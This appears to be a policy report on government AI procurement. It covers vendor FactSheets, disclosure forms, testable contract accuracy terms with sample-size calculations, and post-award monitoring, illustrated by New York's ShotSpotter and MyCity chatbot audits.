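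Wordly, which sells live translation for meetings, wrote on the City of San José's *AI FactSheet* that it uses models that third parties trained on data they had collected, with different models for different languages. It added that all these suppliers stipulate that they collected their data legally. The city therefore has Wordly's account of what several unnamed companies told Wordly. Standard answers for common models would save vendors time, but they could include only what the developers choose to release. A city that wants more needs the developer's cooperation, for example through a flow-down clause, which obliges a vendor to pass a duty on to its suppliers.

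These explanations account better for missing information about training data than for missing performance results. A vendor that cannot describe OpenAI's training data can still run its own chatbot on several hundred typical questions and count the wrong answers. Publishing the count would not reveal the vendor's methods, though it might show that a rival's product is better. Some of the 21 vendors without results may have had figures they preferred not to share, and others may never have run a proper test. The study cannot show which vendors did which, but a buyer can find out by asking for the test report.

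### The FactSheet as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues want cities to keep the form. They argue that it works badly as an evaluation and better as the start of a relationship in which the vendor discloses more over time. One city's privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the city not to use the form to trap it.

An agency can also use a weak answer to decide what to ask next. One vendor wrote that the conditions for poor results "totally depend on the use case". An agency could reply by describing its own use and asking for results on it. Another vendor said it managed bias through mandatory human review, so the agency would still need to find out who the reviewers are and how often they change a result. In TechBetter's *New research*, Ravit Dotan, one of the study's four authors, advises agencies to judge a FactSheet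 by whether it tells them enough to begin this discussion. She also advises vendors to stop treating the form as a brochure.

This is good advice for a city with time and expertise, but asking follow-up questions takes more knowledge than using the form, and many cities lack that knowledge. Formal competitions can also restrict private contact with bidders, so much of the conversation has to happen before the solicitation or through written questions. A vendor's spoken reassurance is of little use later unless someone writes it into the contract.

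### Compulsory forms

*How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo, proposes a firmer approach, in which a vendor would have to complete a fact sheet to win a contract and again to renew it. The vendor would also have to update the sheet whenever it retrained the model or the system's use changed. The sheet would cover most of the subjects on the Coalition's form, plus bias audit results for legally protected groups and rules for deleting data. Kim and Kesari want the requirement tied to the purchase because a government loses most of its bargaining power once it signs.

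Their proposal would give vendors a strong reason to return the form, but a vendor could still fill it with empty answers. The Coalition's review mostly checks whether a FactSheet is complete, and many of the forms that scored 1 in the study would pass. Kim and Kesari compare their fact sheet to a nutrition label. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes policies based on that comparison for paying too little attention to research on what makes disclosure effective. Food labels are useful partly because manufacturers report the same quantities in the same units, whereas each vendor chooses its own metric and test for the FactSheet. If a state makes the form a condition of award, it should also set a minimum for the answers, such as a numerical result, the test date and a description of the test data.

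California tried a compulsory form and gave it up. The California Department of General Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2024) had six questions for companies whose work for the state involved generative AI. An incomplete answer could disqualify a bidder or void the contract. The form had no question on training data or performance. One question required the company to explain how its system was "not adversely affecting" decisions about matters such as housing and jobs, which encourages companies to offer reassurance more than evidence. The form did require companies to name every model in the product and its owner, so the state could see which developers it depended on.

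The department dropped the form in February 2025 without giving a reason in its bulletin, *Updated Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases* (2025). Under the replacement wording in *Solicitations* (2025), bidders must notify the state in writing if they will supply generative AI or use it in work that materially affects the contract, but they do not have to name the model. *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025) requires the agency's chief information officer to assess the risk after a notification. The new rule helps the state find AI in its purchases, but the officer still has to obtain the technical facts needed for the assessment.

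Other public bodies still use forms. San Francisco's administrative code requires departments and vendors to answer 22 standardized questions, and the city publishes the preliminary results as the *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)*. The State Bar of California's *Vendor AI FactSheet* (2026) has vendors tick boxes to show whether they use AI in the product, in operations that process the Bar's data, or only in other internal work. Tick boxes leave less room for sales language and make answers easier to compare. They suit questions about where a vendor uses AI, but an agency would still need figures and a description of the tests to judge accuracy.

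Canada and Brazil have built exhaustive technical checklists into government purchasing, but *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) argues that governments have too few AI experts to complete such assessments.

### Confidential answers

A form could put intended use, accuracy and known limits in a public section and the vendor's methods in a confidential annex. This would address vendors' fear that competitors will read everything. It might also produce better answers, though evidence for this is missing. Some of the 39 FactSheets had restricted access, but Kuehnert and colleagues did not report whether those scored higher.

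Residents and outside researchers could not check a confidential annex, and vendors would have a reason to move embarrassing facts into it. Kim and Kesari describe an Idaho agency that refused to reveal its formula for allocating benefits on the grounds that it was a vendor's trade secret. An agency could limit these problems by deciding in advance what must stay public. Error rates should stay public because people affected by a system have a strong interest in knowing them, and they reveal little about how it works. The agency would also need legal advice before promising secrecy, since a public records law may override the promise.

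### Binding answers

The Coalition's contract addendum requires a vendor to keep its FactSheet accurate. Under the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan*, officials use a vendor's answers about bias testing, security and training data when they decide what the contract should require. If the contract makes an answer a promise, a false answer can be a breach.

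But the threat of liability may make answers vaguer. A vendor that would otherwise write "79.5%" may write "high accuracy" instead, which a city can't measure. Binding answers can also weaken the trust that Kuehnert and colleagues recommend, because a vendor will speak less freely if its lawyer has to approve every sentence. A city could treat the first FactSheet as informal and then, before signing, agree with the vendor on a short list of specific answers that will be binding.

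### Outside review

Kuehnert and colleagues recommend combining FactSheets with independent audits, small pilots and tests of the system. They also suggest that governments share their experience of products, and advise the Coalition not to certify a product's quality based on its FactSheet alone. Agencies already rely on outside certificates for security, such as SOC 2, but there is no comparable certificate for a model's behavior, bias or suitability for a particular public service.

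A small vendor may not be able to afford an audit for every product. A general audit may also miss local problems, such as errors in handling a city's street names or the languages its residents speak. The cost of an audit is easier to justify for systems that can do serious harm. Michigan's automated unemployment system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Kim and Kesari report that the system had a 93% false-positive rate and that its contract had no meaningful provision for independent performance audits. The state later paid $20 million to settle a class action.

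When a city can't audit a vendor, it can still check some answers itself. Wordly gave San José a vague statement about its suppliers' training data, but city staff also tried the translation system before putting it into use. In its review, the city noted that auditors could compare the system's transcript of a meeting with the English audio. That comparison would show whether the system had written down what people said, though not where the training data came from.

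## Writing contract terms that can be tested

A requirement that an AI system be "accurate and unbiased" is hard to enforce. Every system makes some errors, and if the contract doesn't say how many are allowed, the vendor can argue that its product is accurate enough. The city has to decide what counts as an error, how it will look for errors and how many it will tolerate before a system can pass or fail.

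Suppose a city buys a chatbot that answers residents' questions about rent assistance, food benefits and child care subsidies in English and Spanish. The vendor is a small software company that built the chatbot on a model developer's system and connected it to the city's web pages. Benefits staff worry that the chatbot will tell eligible residents they don't qualify, and that those residents will never apply.

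### The parts of a testable term

A complete term has eight parts. The city's first draft might look like this:

| Part | First draft for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Behavior | Answers do not mislead residents about whether they qualify, for how much, or by when they must apply |
| Conditions of use | The version residents will use, working from a saved copy of the city's benefits pages |
| Test cases | Questions picked at random from residents' past emails and call notes, with personal details removed |
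| Metric | Share of answers that are misleading, as scored by two caseworkers, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Threshold | No more than 5% misleading, and no more than 20% of questions referred to staff |
| Sample size | 500 questions, of which 400 are in English and 100 in Spanish |
| Who runs the test | City staff |
| Remedy | The vendor has ten business days to fix the chatbot before a retest with new questions; after a second failure the city can cancel without paying |

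The contract must describe behavior that a person can observe in an answer. "Accurate" could mean that the chatbot found the right web page, that it summarized the page faithfully, or that a resident who relied on the answer would do the right thing. Benefits staff care most about what residents do, so the draft counts misleading sentences as errors, but not clumsy ones.

Specifying the conditions of use prevents a likely dispute over who is responsible for a wrong answer. If a city web page gives last year's income limit, the chatbot will probably repeat it, and the vendor will reasonably blame the city. Staff can correct the pages, save a copy, and judge every answer against that copy.

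The test cases should resemble the questions residents ask. People misspell program names, ask two things at once and forget to mention how many children they have. Questions invented by a vendor may be much tidier. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026), a nonprofit that advises governments on procurement, tells purchasers to ask for real-world data instead of benchmarks from controlled environments.

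A single metric can reward the wrong behavior. A chatbot tested only on whether it misleads people could pass by telling everyone to call the benefits office, so the draft also limits referrals. The right metric also depends on the task. The DC Office of Contracting and Procurement's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Procurement Handbook* (2025) suggests judging a meeting summary by whether it records decisions and next steps correctly, and a drafted memo by how long staff take to correct it.

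A software contract template from the City and County of San Francisco (2026) already provides for an acceptance test plan. A city can put the eight parts into such a plan without needing a new legal mechanism.

### How existing terms compare

The best-known American model is the Vendor Agreement, a contract addendum from the GovAI Coalition. The coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) describes it as having ten provisions on responsible AI, with requirements on performance, algorithmic bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing. Staff can check from documents whether a vendor has met the FactSheet requirement, but an agency's lawyers, purchasing officers and technology staff have to add any performance or bias thresholds when they adapt the text.

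The District of Columbia's addendum covers similar subjects. It requires the vendor to report the system's accuracy and give the District a way to monitor it, but sets no minimum accuracy. The vendor must also let a person override the system's outputs, a requirement an official could test in a few minutes.

The remedy in the District's addendum is more detailed than its performance terms. If the District decides that a system does not adequately support its AI policies, the vendor has ten calendar days to fix the problem, for example by changing the system's behavior, limiting its functions or replacing it with something that doesn't use AI. But the District makes that decision at its "sole discretion", so a vendor cannot predict what would lead to it.

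The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Terms* (2026) of WMATA, the Washington area's transit agency, require vendors to do whatever testing is needed to ensure that outputs are "reliable, explainable, fit for purpose, safe, and free from discriminatory impact". The terms set no metric or threshold for any of these qualities, so two engineers could examine the same chatbot and disagree about whether it meets each one.

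The California Department of General Services' *Generative AI ITGP*, a section of the state's general provisions for technology contracts, requires generative AI to be "equitable, non-discriminatory, and reasonably well-designed" to avoid harm. It also makes the vendor liable for any hallucination that has an adverse impact on the work. This is a strong remedy because one bad answer can be enough to trigger it. But the definition of a hallucination covers only output that is "not based on real or existing data". If the benefits chatbot repeated an outdated income limit from a real web page, the answer would be false but would probably fall outside the definition.

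For systems the state rates as moderate or high risk, departments must add the California Department of Technology's *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025). The vendor must track the accuracy, relevance and bias of the output using "suitable metrics and methods", and share the results and the underlying output with the state. This gives the state much better evidence than a FactSheet does, but the provisions again set no threshold.

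Departments cannot change these standard terms without the state's approval, according to California's *GenAI disclosure and contract language*. A department that wants a numerical limit would therefore do best to put it in the statement of work, the part of a contract that describes the particular job.

The disclosure form that the California Department of General Services dropped in 2025 collected written answers that could be checked, but it set no standard that a system could be tested against.

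Amsterdam's clauses focus on transparency. *Redefining smart city platforms*, a guide from the United Nations initiative U4SSC, cites those clauses and lists similar duties in more detail. Under this guide, suppliers should disclose the choices, parties and risks involved in creating a model. They should also give the buyer the source code and the model itself so that the buyer can explain them to residents. Few American vendors would agree to that much disclosure. Even if the benefits vendor did, the city would still have to ask the chatbot questions to find out how often it was wrong.

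The European model clauses that grew out of Amsterdam's work leave the remedy to the buyer. The European Commission (2023) draft contains no conditions on acceptance, payment or liability, because buyers are meant to attach it to an agreement that already has them. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* reports that a revised version aligned with the EU's AI Act followed in March 2025.

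The California Department of Tax and Fee Administration's signed *Agreement 2023-4207* (2024) required 95% accuracy from an AI assistant for call-center staff. The table sorts examples from these documents by how a buyer could check them.

| Source | A system can pass or fail | Staff can check from documents | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC Office of Contracting and Procurement | A person can override outputs | The vendor updates its FactSheet yearly and within 30 days of a substantive change | Bias is "effectively managed" |
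| WMATA | None | Each order lists the third-party AI in the product | Outputs are "safe" and "fit for purpose" |
| California Department of General Services | An output is not a harmful hallucination, judged case by case | The vendor gives written notice of previously unreported generative AI | AI is "equitable" and "reasonably well-designed" |
| California Department of Technology | Generated material that affects the work carries a watermark or similar label | The vendor shares its quality measurements | The vendor's metrics are "suitable" |
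| Amsterdam's clauses, as Prinsen and Naves describe them | None listed | Technical and procedural transparency | Explainability, unless the city decides who must understand the explanation |
| California Department of Tax and Fee Administration | 95% accuracy, once the parties agree how to score it; encryption of data | The vendor delivers a test plan and test report | The tool is "user-friendly" and "intuitive" |

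Vague terms, such as a broad promise of safety, are still useful because nobody can write a test for every failure. They might help a city in a dispute over a failure its staff didn't foresee, such as a chatbot that reveals one resident's application to another. The city should keep them and add testable terms for the failures it can foresee.

Governments can repeat weak contract terms even after a public failure. Michigan signed a $78 million contract with Deloitte to replace its faulty unemployment system. The Federation of American Scientists found that this contract, too, had no meaningful provisions for bias testing or independent performance audits.

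### A signed contract with a 95% requirement

The California tax department's assistant searches tax guidance to help staff answer callers' questions. The vendor, SymSoft Solutions, had to write a test plan, run the tests and send the state a report. Up to 50 users would then try the assistant for 15 business days. The state alone decided whether to accept each piece of work. SymSoft had five business days to revise anything the state sent back, and the state could end the agreement if it rejected the revision.

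This is far more than most contracts contain, but the statement of work leaves out the test questions, the sample size and the scoring rule. If the assistant answered 19 of 20 questions correctly, it would meet a 95% requirement, but with so few questions its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. SymSoft's test plan could fill these gaps, subject to the state's approval, but SymSoft would then be proposing the difficulty of its own test.

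The requirement, "Document result accuracy of at least 95 percent", is also ambiguous. If "document" is a verb, SymSoft had to record that the assistant's results were at least 95% accurate. If it is a noun, the requirement may only have covered whether the assistant found the right document. An assistant that found the right tax guide but summarized it wrongly could pass under the second reading. A scoring rule with two or three worked examples would have made the meaning clear.

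The remedy was unusual because the agreement capped payment for the trial at $1, so the state had almost no money to withhold. SymSoft's incentive was the chance of a larger contract, because the state would consider the trial's results when choosing who advanced. The State of California's *California signs partnerships to utilize GenAI* (2024) describes the same $1 terms for all five vendors in that round. In April 2025 the state kept SymSoft's assistant, which uses Anthropic's Claude, under a one-year contract worth up to $444,600, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Tax Department Keeps GenAI Use at Call Center* (2025).

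### How many test cases are enough

The benefits chatbot's worst common error would be to tell an eligible person not to apply. Suppose the city wants to show that this happens less than 1% of the time when eligible residents ask whether they qualify. It must then work out how many such questions the chatbot has to answer without making the error.

Imagine a chatbot that fails exactly 1% of the time. It has a 0.99 chance of getting any one question right. If the questions are independent, its chance of getting *n* questions right in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, or 0.99ⁿ. The city wants this chance to be below 5%, so that a chatbot at the limit would rarely get through by luck:

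0.99ⁿ < 0.05

n > ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.07

If the chatbot answers 299 questions with no failure, the city can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is under 1%. A chatbot that fails 1% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of answering that many questions without a failure, and one that fails more often would have an even smaller chance. Fewer than 299 questions would not be enough to reach 95% confidence.

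The calculation assumes that staff pick the questions at random from those the chatbot will face. If they instead wrote 299 versions of one question about rent assistance, they would learn almost nothing about how it handles food benefits, even if it answered every one correctly. A lower limit also requires many more questions. To show a failure rate under 0.1%, the city would need 2,995 questions with no failure, so this method is poorly suited to rare, severe failures.

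A zero-failure test often rejects good products. A chatbot that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has about a 22% chance of answering all 299 questions without a failure. The city can make the test fairer by asking more questions and allowing a few failures. With 628 questions and up to two failures allowed, the confidence stays at 95% and this chatbot's chance of passing rises to about 39%.

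Allowing retests gives a bad product a better chance of passing. A chatbot that fails on 1% of questions has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-question test on a single attempt, but about a 14% chance of passing at least one of three attempts. The contract should limit the number of attempts and require new questions each time.

Suppose the city runs the 500-question test from its first draft of the contract. Caseworkers find 8 misleading answers among the 400 in English and 8 among the 100 in Spanish. The total is 16 out of 500, or 3.2%, so the chatbot is under the 5% limit and passes. Under the draft's terms, the city would have to accept it even though the error rate is 8% in Spanish, compared with 2% in English.

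The city can't be sure from 100 questions that the Spanish version has failed. The 95% confidence interval for the Spanish error rate, which is the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result, runs from about 4% to 15%, so it includes the 5% limit. With 100 questions, the city could be confident that the rate was below 5% only if it found no more than one error, and confident that it was above 5% only if it found at least ten.

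The results are good evidence that Spanish speakers get worse answers. If the chatbot had the same error rate in both languages, Spanish answers would account for this large a share of the errors by chance less than 1% of the time. The city cannot yet say, however, whether the Spanish answers breach the limit.

The solution is to give each language its own limit and enough questions. With 400 Spanish questions and the same 8% error rate, the confidence interval would narrow to about 6% to 11%, entirely above the limit. A larger sample also makes a lucky pass less likely. A chatbot with a true Spanish error rate of 8% would score 5% or better on 100 questions about 18% of the time, but on 400 questions less than 2% of the time. The city's revised clause could read:

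> City staff shall select 400 English and 400 Spanish questions at random from residents' past questions. Using the saved copy of the City's benefits pages, the chatbot shall not, in either language, give misleading answers to more than 5% of the questions or refer more than 20% to staff. Two caseworkers shall score each answer under the attached guide. If the chatbot fails, the Vendor has ten business days to correct it, and the City shall test it once more with new questions. If it fails again, the City may cancel without payment.

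This clause replaces "unbiased" with equal limits for two groups. The city could instead limit the gap between them, but then a chatbot that was equally bad in both languages would pass. Each additional group, such as older residents or people with disabilities, would need several hundred questions of its own, so the city has to choose the groups it has most reason to worry about. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026), a checklist for criminal justice buyers, recommends evidence of bias testing across groups and fairness metrics suited to the context.

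### Choosing how to run the test

A fixed error limit, such as 5%, is easy to publish in a solicitation, and every bidder knows what it has to achieve, but the number can be arbitrary. If benefits staff mislead callers 10% of the time, a chatbot with a 6% error rate would fail even though it would improve the service. If staff are wrong only 1% of the time, a chatbot could pass and make the service worse. The DC Office of Contracting and Procurement considers it best to evaluate an AI tool by comparing it with a human doing the same task.

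Comparing a chatbot with staff takes more work than testing it against a fixed limit, because staff have to answer the same questions and scorers should not know which answers came from the chatbot. It also needs larger samples, since both error rates are uncertain. If staff misled residents on 20 of 500 questions and the chatbot on 16, chance could explain the difference. In a city with few Spanish-speaking caseworkers, staff may answer Spanish questions poorly, so a chatbot could match them and still mislead many people. The most practical approach is to measure staff performance before the solicitation and use the result to set a fixed limit.

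The city must also decide whether to publish its test questions. If it does, bidders could see what the city expects and challenge unfair questions. They could also tune the chatbot to those questions or write the answers in by hand, and the score would no longer predict how it handles other questions. Secret questions give a better estimate, but they do not stay secret for long, because a vendor that hosts a chatbot can usually read what testers type into it. The city could publish the scoring guide and 50 sample questions, keep the real test secret if public records law allows, and replace the test questions after each use.

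If the vendor runs the test, the city saves money and the vendor can use tools it already has. SymSoft tested its own assistant this way. But a vendor wants to pass, and it can choose easy questions, score generously or leave out a bad run. A city that runs the test itself avoids this conflict of interest but may lack the technical skill. The city and vendor can also divide the work, with city staff choosing the questions and scoring the answers while the vendor feeds the questions through the system. Staff can then type a few dozen of the questions into the public chat window to check that residents would get similar answers.

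### Vendors' objections

Testing costs money. If two caseworkers each spend three minutes on each of the 800 answers, scoring alone takes 80 hours of staff time. As with audits, a city can reserve large tests for high-risk systems and use a few dozen questions for the rest, as long as staff remember that a small test can prove little.

The cost could also shut out small firms. A large company can spread the expense of testing over hundreds of customers, while the benefits vendor may have five. The city can reduce this disadvantage by supplying the questions and scorers. Cities can also share materials. By August 2025, nine agencies had pooled about 26,900 translation pairs in 15 languages through the GovAI Coalition. Benefits rules vary by place, so shared questions would need local answers, but cities would not have to start from scratch. A fair test may even help a small firm by letting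 it outscore a better-known competitor.

Caseworkers can score a chatbot's open-ended answers even though the wording varies, by checking whether each answer gives the right income limit, the right deadline and a correct next step. This makes the answers testable even though, according to a National Law Review article on AI vendor contracts, opaque and unpredictable systems are hard to address in contract provisions. If the two scorers often disagree in a practice round, the scoring guide is too vague, and the city should rewrite it before payment depends on it. Qualities such as warmth are harder to score consistently, so they are better left out of a pass-or-fail test.

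Some vendors refuse to promise accuracy. ACA's *Artificial Intelligence Addendum*, a compliance company's standard terms for its customers, disclaims any warranty that AI output will be accurate or suitable for a particular purpose, and makes the customer responsible for deciding how to use it. Vendors have good reason not to guarantee every answer, but a 5% limit is a much smaller commitment because it only restricts how often the chatbot can be wrong.

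Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic expectations about accuracy or transparency can prolong negotiations or make them fail. It advises buyers of off-the-shelf products to compare the vendor's standard license with their own requirements, since they have less room to write new terms than buyers of custom systems do.

If the benefits vendor rejects any accuracy limit but agrees to a test, the city can try a short pilot before committing to a full contract. The District of Columbia's purchasing rules allow special pilot procurements for new technology, and its handbook recommends them for testing an AI tool on a small scale. The city could put its 800 questions to the chatbot during the pilot and buy the full service only if the results were good enough.

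## Checking the system after the contract is signed

An acceptance test shows how a system handled one set of cases before the city began to rely on it. The city may then use the system for years, while residents ask new questions and the model inside the product sometimes changes. Someone has to keep checking that the system meets the contract and keep records in case the city and the vendor later disagree.

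### Who checks what

Two officials usually share this work. A contract administrator monitors the vendor's performance day to day, and a contracting officer has the authority to change or end the contract. The table, based partly on the DC Office of Contracting and Procurement's handbook, shows how a city could divide the tasks.

| Task | Who does it | Records that show it was done |
|---|---|---|
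| Acceptance test | Agency staff run or supervise the test, and the contracting officer accepts or rejects the system | Test questions, scored answers, the version tested and a signed acceptance |
| Monitoring in use | The contract administrator, with an expert from the agency | Dated samples of outputs with their scores, and the vendor's performance reports |
| Complaints and incidents | Residents and staff report problems, and the vendor investigates | A log of each complaint, the vendor's findings and any change to the system |
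| Audit | An auditor from outside the agency | Document requests, the documents supplied, the findings and the agency's reply |
| Renewal | The agency decides whether it still wants the system, and the purchasing office negotiates | A performance evaluation completed before the renewal date |
| Remedy | The contracting officer | Written notice of the failure, the deadline, the retest results and any credit or refund |

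In the District of Columbia, contract administrators must evaluate the vendor on every contract worth more than $100,000. For AI tools, the purchasing office tells them to focus on five questions, including how well the product met its specifications and how well the vendor resolved problems. They score each from 0 to 5 and explain the score in writing. The purchasing office can use the results when it decides on later option years and future contracts, so a vendor with a poor score could lose business. But none of the five questions is about how often the AI was wrong, so accuracy affects the score only if the contract sets a standard for it.

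The District defines an AI incident as a document, such as a legal claim, a complaint or an incident report, that alleges harm or near harm from an AI tool. This definition gives officials a clear starting point, but it misses harm to people who never complain, so staff also need to read a sample of the system's ordinary answers.

If the contracting officer asks, a District vendor must investigate an incident and report its findings. The officer can also order the vendor to stop using the system immediately. At the end of the District's ten-day correction period, the vendor must provide evidence that the system is either ready for use again or unsuitable. Because the vendor supplies this evidence, the city would be wise to run its own retest.

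Audit rights matter because an agency can give auditors only the records it has. AI vendors often hold the logs and test reports, so the contract should require them to keep these records for a stated period and let the city's auditors inspect them.

If correction fails, a contract can allow the agency stronger remedies, such as withholding payments, claiming fee credits or terminating the contract. Termination is a weak threat when an agency cannot work without the system. The District tells agencies to require a transition plan from vendors so that the agencies can switch providers without serious disruption. Switching will be easier for an agency that asks for this plan before signing.

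### When the model changes after the test

A vendor can replace a product's model, rewrite the model's instructions or connect the product to different data without changing the product's name or appearance. The model developer may also update the model without the vendor noticing. After any of these changes, the accuracy measured in the acceptance test may no longer apply, and the city may not know. In the District's sample FactSheet, a fictitious company updates its model every year, and customers who decline the update cannot keep using the system.

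Requiring the vendor to notify the city of changes to its system is the protection that takes the least work. The vendor still has to track its changes, and someone at the city has to read the notices and decide which ones matter. In the District, the contracting officer passes a notice to the agency and the technology office, which can ask for a new risk analysis. The purchasing office then decides whether to amend the contract.

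The District's handbook says vendors must report any change to AI technology after the award, but the contract clause it relies on covers only "previously unreported AI technology". A vendor that moves to a new version of a disclosed model could therefore argue that it has nothing to report. It would still have to update its FactSheet within 30 days of a substantive change, but residents could be using the new version during that time. A better clause would list the changes vendors must report and require notice before they take effect.

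The city can also require the vendor to keep the tested version of the model in place for an agreed period. This is the most direct way to keep the test results valid, but the city gives up improvements and possibly security fixes, and the vendor may charge extra to maintain a separate version. A vendor that rents its model from a developer can keep this promise only while the developer still offers that version. Even if the model stays the same, the system's answers may change if it draws on web pages that the city edits.

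Retesting shows whether a change made the system worse, but it takes staff time. For the benefits chatbot described earlier, scoring a full test took 80 hours. Repeating it for four updates a year would take 320 hours, or eight weeks of one person's time. The city could run the full test only for a new model and ask the chatbot the same 50 questions every month. If the error rate rose from 4% to 20%, staff would expect ten errors instead of two. The short test can reveal a large change that the vendor never announced, though it would miss a small decline.

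A right to refuse lets a city block a change to the system. The District can order a vendor to stop using new or undisclosed AI that materially affects how the service works, its risks or the vendor's performance, until the District approves it. A city can only use this right in practice if it can stay on the old version, return the work to staff or leave with a refund. Otherwise it may lose the service while it decides.

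For a low-risk product, notice and a short monthly test are probably enough. A system that affects people's income or liberty justifies the cost of a full retest and a right to refuse.

### ShotSpotter and the 90% target

Monitoring can also fail because the contract measures the wrong thing. New York City's police use ShotSpotter, a network of street sensors that listen for gunfire. Software classifies each suspicious sound, then a vendor employee reviews the recording and decides whether to alert the police. The New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* examined the contract. By June 2023 the police had paid the vendor, now called SoundThinking, $45.4 million.

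When the police renewed the contract in 2021, they added a performance standard. The system had to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covered and locate it to within 25 meters, not counting silenced weapons or very small ammunition. The score came from this formula:

score = alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings not detected + shootings wrongly dismissed)

"Alerts sent" includes false alarms. If a reviewer mistakes a car's backfire for a gunshot, the alert adds one to both the top and the bottom of the fraction, which raises the score.

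In Manhattan in February 2022, the system sent 105 alerts, failed to detect 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5. Its score was 105/135, or 78%. With the same 30 failures, it would have scored 90% if it had sent 270 alerts, even if all 165 extra alerts were false.

The formula also doesn't show how many real shootings the system caught. Suppose 20% of the February alerts were real, the highest share the auditors found in any month they sampled. The system would then have caught 21 shootings and failed on 30, a detection rate of 41%. The true rate could be quite different because some gunfire leaves no evidence, whether or not the system detects it.

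The auditors counted an alert as confirmed if there was evidence of a shooting, such as shell casings, a victim, a witness or a 911 call. In the eight months they sampled, 8% to 20% of alerts met this test. In June 2023 officers responded to 940 alerts and confirmed 122 shootings. They judged 47 alerts unfounded and could not confirm the other 771. Investigating those 818 alerts would have taken about 427 hours even if only one officer had gone to each. In the first half of 2023, the contract score was above 90% in all five boroughs, while the share of confirmed alerts never exceeded 13%.

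If a target penalizes missed gunfire but not false alerts, a vendor could meet it by sending an alert whenever its reviewers are unsure. The auditors did not show that ShotSpotter's reviewers did this deliberately. The company said it had moved and replaced sensors to improve its results in Harlem, where noise and dense buildings interfered with detection.

The police objected to judging the system by confirmed shootings, because officers may find no evidence after a real shooting and later investigation may change the result. The company also said the auditors had used the wrong metrics, according to Smart Cities Dive. The system had some measurable benefits. Nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023. Officers also arrived an average of 1 minute and 38 seconds faster after an alert than after a 911 call about outdoor gunfire, less than the five-minute advantage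 that public data had suggested.

The police said they would consider a better standard but that the auditors had not recommended one. One option is to compare how often officers find physical evidence after an alert with how often they find it after a 911 call about gunfire. Shootings that leave no evidence would lower both rates, so they alone could not easily explain a large gap. The contract could then limit false alarms as well as missed shootings.

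The financial penalty was also small. If the score for a borough fell below 90% in two months of a quarter, the police were due a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. A vendor that failed in all four quarters would lose eight weeks' fees, about 15% of the year's total. Manhattan's scores were low enough to trigger a credit in the second and third quarters of 2022, assuming the contract used calendar quarters. In their findings, the auditors do not mention whether the police claimed either credit.

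The auditors also had trouble checking where the vendor had placed its sensors, because the vendor kept the exact locations secret, even from the police. An earlier privacy review had recommended this. A contract could protect privacy and still let auditors see the locations in confidence.

These performance figures are now more than three years old. The auditors advised the police not to renew the contract without a fuller evaluation, but the police replied that dropping the system could endanger the public. In February 2025 Comptroller Brad Lander refused to register the renewal (New York City Comptroller, *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, 2025). His registration power covers only procedure, so he based the refusal on procedural problems, including an extra one-year extension option that city rules did not allow, and not on false alarms.

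Thirteen days later, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. Replying to Lander's refusal, the company had pointed to the contract's financial penalties for missing service standards, but Lander's complaint was that it still had no incentive to reduce false alarms.

### The MyCity chatbot

In September 2023 New York City launched its MyCity chatbot, which used Microsoft's AI service, to answer business owners' questions. In March 2024 journalists found that it wrongly said that businesses could legally take workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could legally reject tenants who paid with housing vouchers. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reported that the city kept the chatbot online and added a warning not to treat its answers as professional advice. The chatbot told a reporter that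 people could use it for professional business advice.

There is little evidence of how the city tested the chatbot before launch. Its Office of Technology and Innovation gave auditors a one-page summary of a test from 2023. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), the auditors could not tell from the summary whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers. Rakesh Malhotra, whose company Nuvalence worked on the chatbot, told a panel in March 2024 that conversations with the city's small business department were always about "How do we get to yes?" The city could have tested the chatbot with little effort by asking it a few dozen questions about tips, cash and vouchers, and city lawyers could have supplied the correct answers.

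After the first report, the journalists twice asked the chatbot a reader's question about withholding rent. It gave two different answers, and neither matched the one the reader had reported. The city might have changed the system, or the model might have varied its answer, as generative models often do. Determining which explanation was right would require a log of the model version, instructions and source pages behind each answer.

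By 2025 the city was monitoring the chatbot, but officials and auditors disagreed about how accurate it was. In its reply to the audit, which the New York City Comptroller (2025) published in full, the technology office said it reviewed answers every week and put the chatbot's accuracy at 95–99%. The Comptroller's staff found that the office had divided by the number of prompts recorded in one category instead of the number of all questions people had asked. Using all the questions, they calculated weekly rates of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. They also noted that the office's accuracy rate did not include answers it had marked as having "Room for Improvement".

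Figures for user feedback differed even more. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of the feedback was negative, while the office said negative feedback was about 2.25% of all responses. Both figures fit the same 50 negative ratings, divided by 70 ratings in the first case and by about 2,200 questions in the second. Neither figure shows how often the answers were wrong, because unhappy users may be more likely to leave a rating and people who believe a wrong answer have no reason to complain.

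The auditors' tests showed that small changes in wording could affect whether the chatbot gave a useful answer. It gave none to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but answered in detail when the auditors moved "kid" to the end. People still learning English could easily run into this problem. The office objected that the auditors had relied on isolated examples, and the auditors acknowledged that their results did not represent all answers. Independent reviewers could have settled much of the argument by scoring the chatbot's answers to a few hundred randomly chosen questions from the logs.

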